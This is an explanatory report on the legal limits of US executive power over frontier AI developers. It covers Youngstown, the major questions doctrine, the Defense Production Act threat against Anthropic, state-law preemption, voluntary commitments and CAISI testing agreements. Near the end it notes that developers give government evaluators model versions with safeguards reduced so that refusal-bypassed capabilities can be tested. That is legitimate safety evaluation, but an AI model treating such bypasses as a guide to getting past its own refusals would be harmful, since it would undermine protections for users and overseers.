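# Government Power over Private AI Developers When No Law Grants It

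## What a president can order and what needs a law

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the United States, and they decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires them to obtain a licence, admit inspectors, or hold back a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time) because an official objects. Since 2023, administrations of both parties have still tried to influence these companies, using statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, the government's purchasing power, and requests that have no legal force but that a company may hesitate to refuse. Whether a given attempt is lawful depends mostly on constitutional rules that are much older than the technology.

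The best-known instrument is the executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Agency officials must follow it because they work for the president. It can bind a private company only if it rests on a statute in which Congress gave the executive the relevant power, or on one of the few powers the Constitution gives the president directly. A president can therefore tell the Commerce Department to study AI models, to stop buying one, or to start writing a rule under an existing law, but needs one of those sources of power to make a developer hand over its test results. When President Joe Biden wanted these results in 2023, his order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traced the demand to that Act's section on gathering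 information.

### The steel seizure case

The limits on presidential orders come largely from Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, a 1952 Supreme Court case about the seizure of steel mills. On 4 April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike to begin just after midnight on 9 April. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defence. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. They won an injunction on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled for the companies by six votes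 to three.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court starts from the premise that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". The government conceded that no statute authorised the order. Two laws permitted seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it described the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, as "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to resolve strikes. The government therefore had to rely on the Constitution. Black rejected its argument from the president's role as commander in chief, because cases about generals in a theatre of war do not extend to labour disputes at home. He also rejected the argument from the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because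 a duty to carry out laws implies that someone else makes them.

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion and added a more flexible account, which later courts have used more than Black's. Jackson wrote that the president's power depends on Congress's position. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority or it may be unclear which has it. Power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, because the president can then win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed Truman's seizure in this last category.

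Suppose a president orders a developer to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

Congress has passed no law letting the Commerce Secretary suspend training runs above a certain size. If it had, a president's order to halt one would have the strongest footing Jackson described, and the developer would have to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power, for example because the halt violates free speech or takes property without compensation. Without such a law, a president who wanted this footing would have to rely on an old statute, such as section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. Bullock and colleagues describe it as authorising the seizure or shutdown of electronic "devices" in a national emergency, "possibly including computers, servers, etc.", though they thought it unlikely that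 any president would try to use it this way. A lawsuit over such an order would be about what Congress meant by a device in the radio era.

A president might cite no statute and rely only on the danger and the office of commander in chief. Since Congress has enacted nothing on training runs, this case fits most naturally in Jackson's zone of twilight, where he said outcomes tend to depend on "the imperatives of events and contemporary imponderables" more than on theory. Proof that a foreign army was about to seize the weights might sway a judge, but a general fear of where the technology is heading probably would not. Jackson would read the command power generously when a president turns it "against the outside world", but not when a president turns it on a lawful economic dispute at home. Black's opinion is even less favorable to the president, because under it congressional silence gives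 the president no power to act.

The president's power would be at its lowest ebb if Congress had set up a procedure and the president skipped it, for example by halting a training run without a court hearing that a statute required. A developer could argue that the president is already in a similar position. Congress has passed laws on defence production, exports and economic emergencies, each with its own conditions, and a president who bypasses all of them resembles Truman, who by Jackson's count had three statutory routes and took none. The government would answer that those laws do not deal with training, so bypassing them does not defy Congress. This answer has some force, because in 1947 Congress had legislated for precisely the kind of strike that Truman faced, and no current statute matches a training run so closely.

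The steel companies had to hand over their mills before arguing their case, and they waited eight weeks for a final ruling. A developer in the same position might lose most of its lead over a competitor in that time. Jackson warned against confusing a president's powers on paper with his real ones, writing that through prestige and party loyalty a president may often "win, as a political leader, what he cannot command under the Constitution". A company that expects to need contracts, permits or goodwill may comply with an order it could have defeated in court.

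### Old statutes and large claims

Jackson thought presidents could still act in a crisis because Congress had long granted powers that "lie dormant in normal times" until a president invokes them. He noted that the attorney general had counted ninety-nine of these in 1939. Such a grant is a standing power, meaning authority from an earlier statute that usually had another purpose. Because no statute addresses frontier AI directly, nearly every legal argument for controlling a developer depends on reading a standing power broadly enough to allow that control, and courts have grown less willing to accept such readings.

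Under the major questions doctrine, judges do not assume that Congress used an ambiguous statute to delegate a decision of vast economic or political importance; they look for clear authorisation. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that a power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not include a power to move the whole country away from coal. It also refused to read a workplace safety law as authorising a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, and in Biden v. Nebraska (2023) it held that a power to "waive or modify" loan rules did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion in student debt. The wording of each statute could have supported the government's reading, but the justices doubted that Congress had intended it, given the size of the claimed power and, often, the fact that no earlier administration had claimed it.

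The largest recent test concerned tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a mainly foreign threat "regulate … importation". In 2025 President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used those words to put duties on goods from all of the country's trading partners. At one stage the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose any tariffs.

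All six justices in the majority accepted Chief Justice John Roberts's reasons for holding that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. IEEPA grants powers through nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and none of them concerns duties. When Congress does delegate tariff power, it uses words like "duty" and sets careful limits. The government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Its reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

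Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the justices as split into three camps. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and their principal opinion argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. Roberts answered that a president must show clear authorisation for a tariff even in emergencies and foreign affairs. But he accepted that Congress may well mean to give presidents wide latitude in many national security matters, and he based much of his argument on the Constitution's grant of the taxing power to Congress alone.

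Courts have repeatedly rejected new claims of power that have enormous economic effects and thin support in the statute's text. An agency's claim that a decades-old statute lets it license all frontier training in the country would fit that pattern. A narrower step with a foreign element would be easier to defend. The tariff ruling left intact IEEPA's powers to block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a president could still use them against a foreign buyer of an American model or a foreign investor in its developer. If the government frames a dispute about a model as one of national security, it is also far from clear that five justices would apply the major questions doctrine at full strength.

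Lower courts found against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions during the appeals, so people kept paying the duties until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Agencies after 2024

A president usually acts on a company through an agency, and courts now defer less to agencies' readings of the law. For forty years, under a 1984 decision called Chevron, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have preferred another. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, in which herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers the government required them to carry. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, and they must respect the agency's choice if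 Congress has plainly left that choice to it, but they no longer have to accept the agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

Before 2024, a regulator could interpret an unclear phrase in an old law to cover AI models and expect some deference in court if the interpretation was plausible. Judges now decide for themselves what the phrase means, so the regulator's interpretation has no advantage over the developer's. This change matters less for laws that openly grant discretion. For instance, the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain what he deems necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act, and a judge who reads those words independently will still find a good deal of discretion in them.

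Loper Bright rested on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies must behave. An agency making a new rule that binds companies must ordinarily publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the significant comments and explain the final version. A company harmed by a final decision can ask a court to set it aside. The court will do so if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required procedure, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. In practice, that last test requires the agency to have considered the relevant evidence and given reasons that fit it. An agency that reverses itself must acknowledge and justify the change.

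These requirements have gaps, several in areas where AI disputes tend to arise. Agencies need not take public comment on military and foreign affairs functions or on grants and contracts, and they can skip it in other cases for good cause, such as an emergency. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Act. The president is not an agency under the Act, so a company sues the officials who carry out an order, as the steelmakers sued Sawyer rather than Truman. Under the Act, a company can generally sue only over a final decision. If an official phones a developer and suggests that it delay a product, there may be no decision to challenge, which leaves the company with constitutional arguments such as the free-speech limits on official pressure.

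### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

An executive order can matter a great deal without changing any law. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that the states were creating a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" for AI companies. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption, but an executive order is not a federal law in that sense, so the order left every existing state AI statute in force.

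Trump could give orders to his own officials. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and other agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants. Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws, in effect conceding that the order could not. A standard clause near the end limits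 all this to what is "consistent with applicable law", so the order gave agencies no new powers.

Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, argue that the order worked anyway, by making legislation riskier for states. They call the result "managed federalism": states keep their authority in theory but hesitate to use it. In Utah, a bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have placed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. It won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. In Arizona, a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media lost momentum after the order. Neither case shows how much of the outcome was due to the order. Industry lobbying alone may have been enough to defeat the Utah bill. The Arizona proposal was at an early stage, and Ko and Stroud know of it from taking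 part in the discussions.

But state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to a Future of Privacy Forum policy director interviewed in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Ko and Stroud anticipate this objection and reply that the number of bills matters less than whether states still try to regulate frontier developers. By June, however, Illinois legislators had almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of large models to have plans against catastrophes and to hire independent auditors to check that they follow those plans. This is the kind of law the order should have deterred. The order seems to have deterred some legislatures and not others.

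The administration also carried out its plan unevenly. Commerce's list was due on 11 March 2026 but had not appeared when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) came out, some time after 24 April. The delay held up other parts of the plan, because the Federal Communications Commission's deadline is counted from the list's publication and the broadband penalty depends on what the list contains.

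Court action came sooner, though not in the form the order suggested. Colorado had passed a law to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring, the only state AI law that Trump singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The AI company xAI sued over it on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, alleging that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies guard against unintended disparities between groups, yet exempts discrimination meant to promote diversity. The law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), thought this was the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. The Associated Press nonetheless reported in June that the White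 House had given no sign of going to court against a state. The two accounts may differ only over whether joining a private company's lawsuit counts. Either way, the department could have made the same equal protection claim without the order.

Colorado made concessions before any final judgment. The AI Law Wiki (2026) records a court-approved pause in enforcement and a compromise bill to remove the law's mandatory bias audits and delay its start to January 2027. xAI's suit and the federal intervention added pressure, although efforts to amend and delay the law were under way before the federal government intervened.

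For developers, the most direct consequence may come from the FTC. In July 2026, months after Trump's deadline, the commission proposed a policy statement under which a company that modifies its model's outputs to comply with a state law, and does not clearly disclose this, could be deceiving consumers under federal law. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the resulting legal risk. The state law would remain valid, but complying with it without clear disclosure would become legally risky. After Loper Bright, a court would not have to defer to the commission on whether its 1914 statute extends that far, but a cautious company may adjust long before anyone takes the question to court.

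The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each of these moves. In November it argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right about presidents acting alone but too broad as a general rule about agencies, since a valid federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power to make it. It is an open question whether Congress gave either commission that power over AI models. A Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still disputing federal preemption at a panel in early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

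### The main standing powers

Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed the powers that a president could apply to frontier AI without new legislation. They concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of models, even though they chose to include some powers that they expected to go unused or to face serious legal challenges. They thought the Defense Production Act, export controls, IEEPA, funding conditions and the FTC's consumer protection powers were the most promising. Their list omits the supply-chain-risk statutes, which later became central to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

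| Statute | Original purpose | What it could reach in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Industrial production for the Korean War | Surveys of developers; priority for government orders |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Licensing of sensitive goods and technology sent abroad | Chips, software and model weights going to foreigners |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Economic measures against foreign threats | AI transactions in which foreigners have an interest |
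| Communications Act, section 606(c) (1934) | Control of communications in war or emergency | Shutdown of devices, possibly including servers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Fair competition, and later consumer protection | Deceptive claims about models; studies of the industry |
| Procurement and grant statutes (various) | Terms for spending public money | Conditions on developers that take federal money |
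| Supply-chain-risk statutes (10 U.S.C. 3252 and a 2018 act) | Protection of government systems from sabotage | Exclusion of an AI supplier from certain contracts |
| Foreign investment review (section 721 of the Defense Production Act) | Security checks on foreign purchases of US firms | Foreign stakes in developers and data centres |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Secrecy of nuclear weapons data | Models that could disclose such data |

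## The Defense Production Act in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers report on their models. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, President Trump's defense secretary, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its Claude model on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth probably had in mind the power to give orders, which is in a different part of the Act from the power to collect information that Biden used.

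The 1950 Act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including those that granted powers to requisition property, set wages and prices, and settle labour disputes. Titles I, III and VII remain. The Act therefore no longer contains a general power to take private property, such as a company's model weights.

Title I gives the president two powers. Under the priorities power, he can require a company to perform a defence contract, known as a rated order, before its other work. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for API access to a model (use over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers), the developer would have to process the Pentagon's requests before other customers'. Under the second, broader power, the president can make any company he finds capable accept a contract, and can allocate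 materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent as he shall deem necessary". During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and, in section 705, the power to demand information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for production that the country needs.

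All three titles depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly widened. It now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents make full use of this definition. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $42 million award in October for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The award rested on Trump's finding that gas capacity is critical to defence operations. An administration that can apply the Act to a civilian pipeline should have little trouble applying it to an AI model that the military already uses.

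### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping to design biological weapons. It is hard to know in advance which models will have such abilities, so the order used a test based on the amount of computation in training. Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

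Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second after allowing for time lost waiting for data. Together the chips do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would need 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach the threshold of 10²⁶. Only a few companies could afford such a run, and no publicly known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so a small firm or a university laboratory could reach it in the same 58 days with 50 of the same chips.

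According to Bullock and colleagues, developers had to report their training activities and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things. By 29 January 2024, Commerce had begun requiring these reports. Six months later it had published no rule or notice setting out the requirement, so outsiders knew little about it beyond the text of the order.

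In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a regulation to make this reporting regular. Every quarter, companies would have to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned within six months. The same would apply to large computing clusters. BIS would then send the companies questions, which they would have to answer within 30 days.

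Critics objected that Biden was turning a survey power into a regulatory one. BIS had mostly used section 705 for "industrial base assessments", in which it asks the companies in one industry about topics such as suppliers and capacity, then writes a report. It had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. A standing duty to report every quarter, with a threshold for who is covered and questions about safety tests, looks more like supervising an industry than studying one. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the requirement was legal. Some critics argued that the Act is about production and not restriction, and some that AI presented no national emergency.

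Bullock and colleagues thought both arguments legally dubious, and the text of the Act mostly supports their view. Section 705 does not depend on a declared emergency, and its wording allows the president to collect information by regulation. Section 4.2 also restricted nothing, so a company that filed its reports could train and release any model, however bad the test results were.

The critics had a better argument about section 705's purpose, because the section covers only information the president thinks is needed to administer the Act. A list of large clusters' owners fits that purpose easily, because the government might one day need to place orders with them. It is less obvious why administering a defence production law requires knowing whether a chatbot can explain how to culture a pathogen. BIS answered that the defence industry would come to depend on these models, so the government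 had to know whether they were safe and reliable. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify questions about almost any product the military might buy.

No court decided the point. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposal. The reporting duty ended with the order, but section 705 had not changed, so a later president could restore the duty in the same way.

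### The threat to compel Anthropic

Thirteen months after the administration dropped Biden's reporting duty, it considered a much stronger use of the same Act. In January 2026, Hegseth had directed that Pentagon contracts for AI must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of what followed. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, the Pentagon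 would label it a supply-chain risk. That label, which Anthropic later fought in court, lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the fullest legal analysis the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Rozenshtein assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and argued that the government's power under it depends on what the government demands. It might demand to receive Claude before other customers, to use Claude on different terms, or to have a different version of Claude.

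Title I of the Act covers "services" as well as materials, and agencies regularly use the priorities power to buy software and information technology. Biden's order also makes it harder for a developer to argue that AI falls outside the Act. A rated order for faster access to Claude would therefore have a strong legal basis, but it would have been of little use to Hegseth, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the conditions on using it.

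Rozenshtein thought the government would most likely demand Claude as it stood, without the two restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product under a different contract, since the weights and capabilities do not change. Facts that came out later in court support this argument. The restrictions on military work were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. It had also given the military looser terms than its commercial customers, such as permission for offensive cyber operations. This makes it harder to describe its terms as a fixed part of the product. Anthropic would answer that it offers Claude to no one without the two restrictions, so the Pentagon would be ordering a service that does not exist.

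The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. These exceptions appear to favour Anthropic, but Commerce can override both, and it answers to the same president as the Pentagon.

The government could instead rely on the allocation power, which refers to "such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Read literally, those words would let the government require a supplier to drop its usage policy. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, described the power's broad language as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Anthropic could reply that the Korean War precedents were about how much metal each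 user received, and that a power to share out scarce goods does not naturally include a power to rewrite a seller's contract. There is little case law to settle this, and Baker found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the president must also find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption of the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an order to a single company might not need them. If it did, Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would weaken the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon could reply that no other model was as good for its purposes, and Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities"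 at the same meeting.

Commentators were divided on this demand. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government. Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, stressed that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. The lack of precedent would have counted against the government in court, though it does not make the demand unlawful.

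The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model no longer resisted certain uses. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unsettled whether the government can use Title I to make a company produce something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have long held that it can. Baker responds that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly, and did not. The government could still argue that retraining is the development of a "critical technology item", which the Act includes in its definition of services.

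Rozenshtein's closest comparison is with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the FBI the authority it wanted. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that gives courts gap-filling powers and does not mention production. The DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position than the FBI. But a judge might be just as reluctant to order engineers to build something their company considers dangerous.

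Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If a developer's choices about how its model should behave are editorial judgments, an order to reverse them would make the company express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Nobody has yet tested the argument on the training of a military model, where the government would say it is buying a tool and has no interest in the company's opinions.

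Rozenshtein also expected the major questions doctrine to weigh against the government, and more so the further a demand went beyond priority access to an existing product. This may overstate the doctrine's force, because the justices had just split over it in the tariff case and the DPA is explicitly a law for directing private industry. The doctrine probably matters most for demands to retrain a model, where the DPA's text gives the government the least support.

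Several critics thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Anthropic "cannot be both" a danger to be expelled from military systems and a supplier that the military could not do without, and concluded that the threats were a negotiating tactic. The Northern California court later made a similar point about the contradiction when it rejected the supply-chain-risk label. However, a buyer can depend on a supplier and distrust it for that very reason, and Hegseth presented the two measures as alternatives. Even so, the government would have found it difficult to defend both in court, because it would have had to argue that national defence required Claude and also that Claude endangered it.

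Bullock expected that if Hegseth issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime under the Act, and would immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The steelmakers did much the same in 1952. The threat might also have worked without an order. Baker observed of the DPA generally that the government can get a result through consultation even when it only might have the authority to require it. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

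On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused on Anthropic's behalf. He said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that current models could not safely and reliably support some uses. Lawfare reported that by the next day the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the DPA and turned to the supply-chain-risk label. The government never had to defend a Title I order against an AI developer, so the questions about terms and retraining remain open.

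### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and recently Congress has done so for a few months at a time. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. A defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law set the current expiry date of 11 December 2026 and changed nothing else in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the House cleared the measure by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and it became law the next day.

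In early December 2026, the Act is still in force, and Title I has the same wording as when Hegseth threatened to use it, but the Act expires within days unless it is extended again. If it lapses, the president loses the power to issue new Title I orders and to demand information under section 705. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that never expire, including the review of foreign investments and the rules for voluntary agreements between companies, but neither of the powers used or threatened against AI developers is among them. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot award new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably still place rated orders under contracts they have already awarded.

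A longer renewal is likely eventually, since the Act has support in both parties and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027. In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass the annual defence bill, which would extend the Act through 2031 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The bill then stalled in the Senate.

A separate House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would also run to 2031 but would narrow Title I. The president could use its priorities power, including to place an order with an AI developer, only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, less than two months after Hegseth's ultimatum. Having to declare an emergency may be a modest obstacle, given that Trump declared one over the trade deficit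 in 2025, but a developer could argue in court that the order did not address the declared emergency.

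## Voluntary safety commitments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

Many AI developers had promised the White House that they would test their models and share what they learned, and Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting order did not cancel those promises. Such a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to the government that no law requires the company to make or keep. Biden and Trump disagreed about most AI policy, but both relied on these promises where they had no statute.

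### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Biden's White House obtained its first set of commitments in July 2023, three months before his executive order, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight promises. They would red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study social risks such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

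The July commitments applied only to future models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that the commitments did not cover. The White House closed this gap for the September signatories by comparing new models with each company's own best model instead.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories included several companies from outside the United States, among them Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, as well as xAI, which had not joined the 2023 promises. The commitments covered risk management, accountability and openness, and centered on the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will handle severe risks from its models.

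### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

The Biden White House set up no system for checking whether companies did what they had promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this from public documents. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company limits model-weight access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met that part of the promise, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

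The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest, 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If they are right, a high score may reflect which companies were willing to sign early more than what signing changed.

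Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this promise as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir, a defence software company, gets no points in one count and full marks in the other. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had published too little to earn any points. This does not prove their security was bad, since only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help an attacker. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to score 67%, so the others could probably have said more.

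Some of the high scores mean little because the promises were easy to keep. The promise to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models met it automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Other promises were worded so loosely that companies could hardly fail them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

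Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably where doing so was good for business anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The promise to share information with governments became much more concrete in August 2024, when the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff test the companies' models directly. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to match its own priorities.

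On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it has testing agreements. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the access that developers give. Evaluators can test models before release and again afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

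NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit a particular model, no penalty and no terms for leaving. Since no statute entitles CAISI to a model, a developer could probably stop cooperating at any time. CAISI also has no power to delay a release if it finds something alarming. The government can reopen the agreements too, as it did with those from 2024 after a new president took office.

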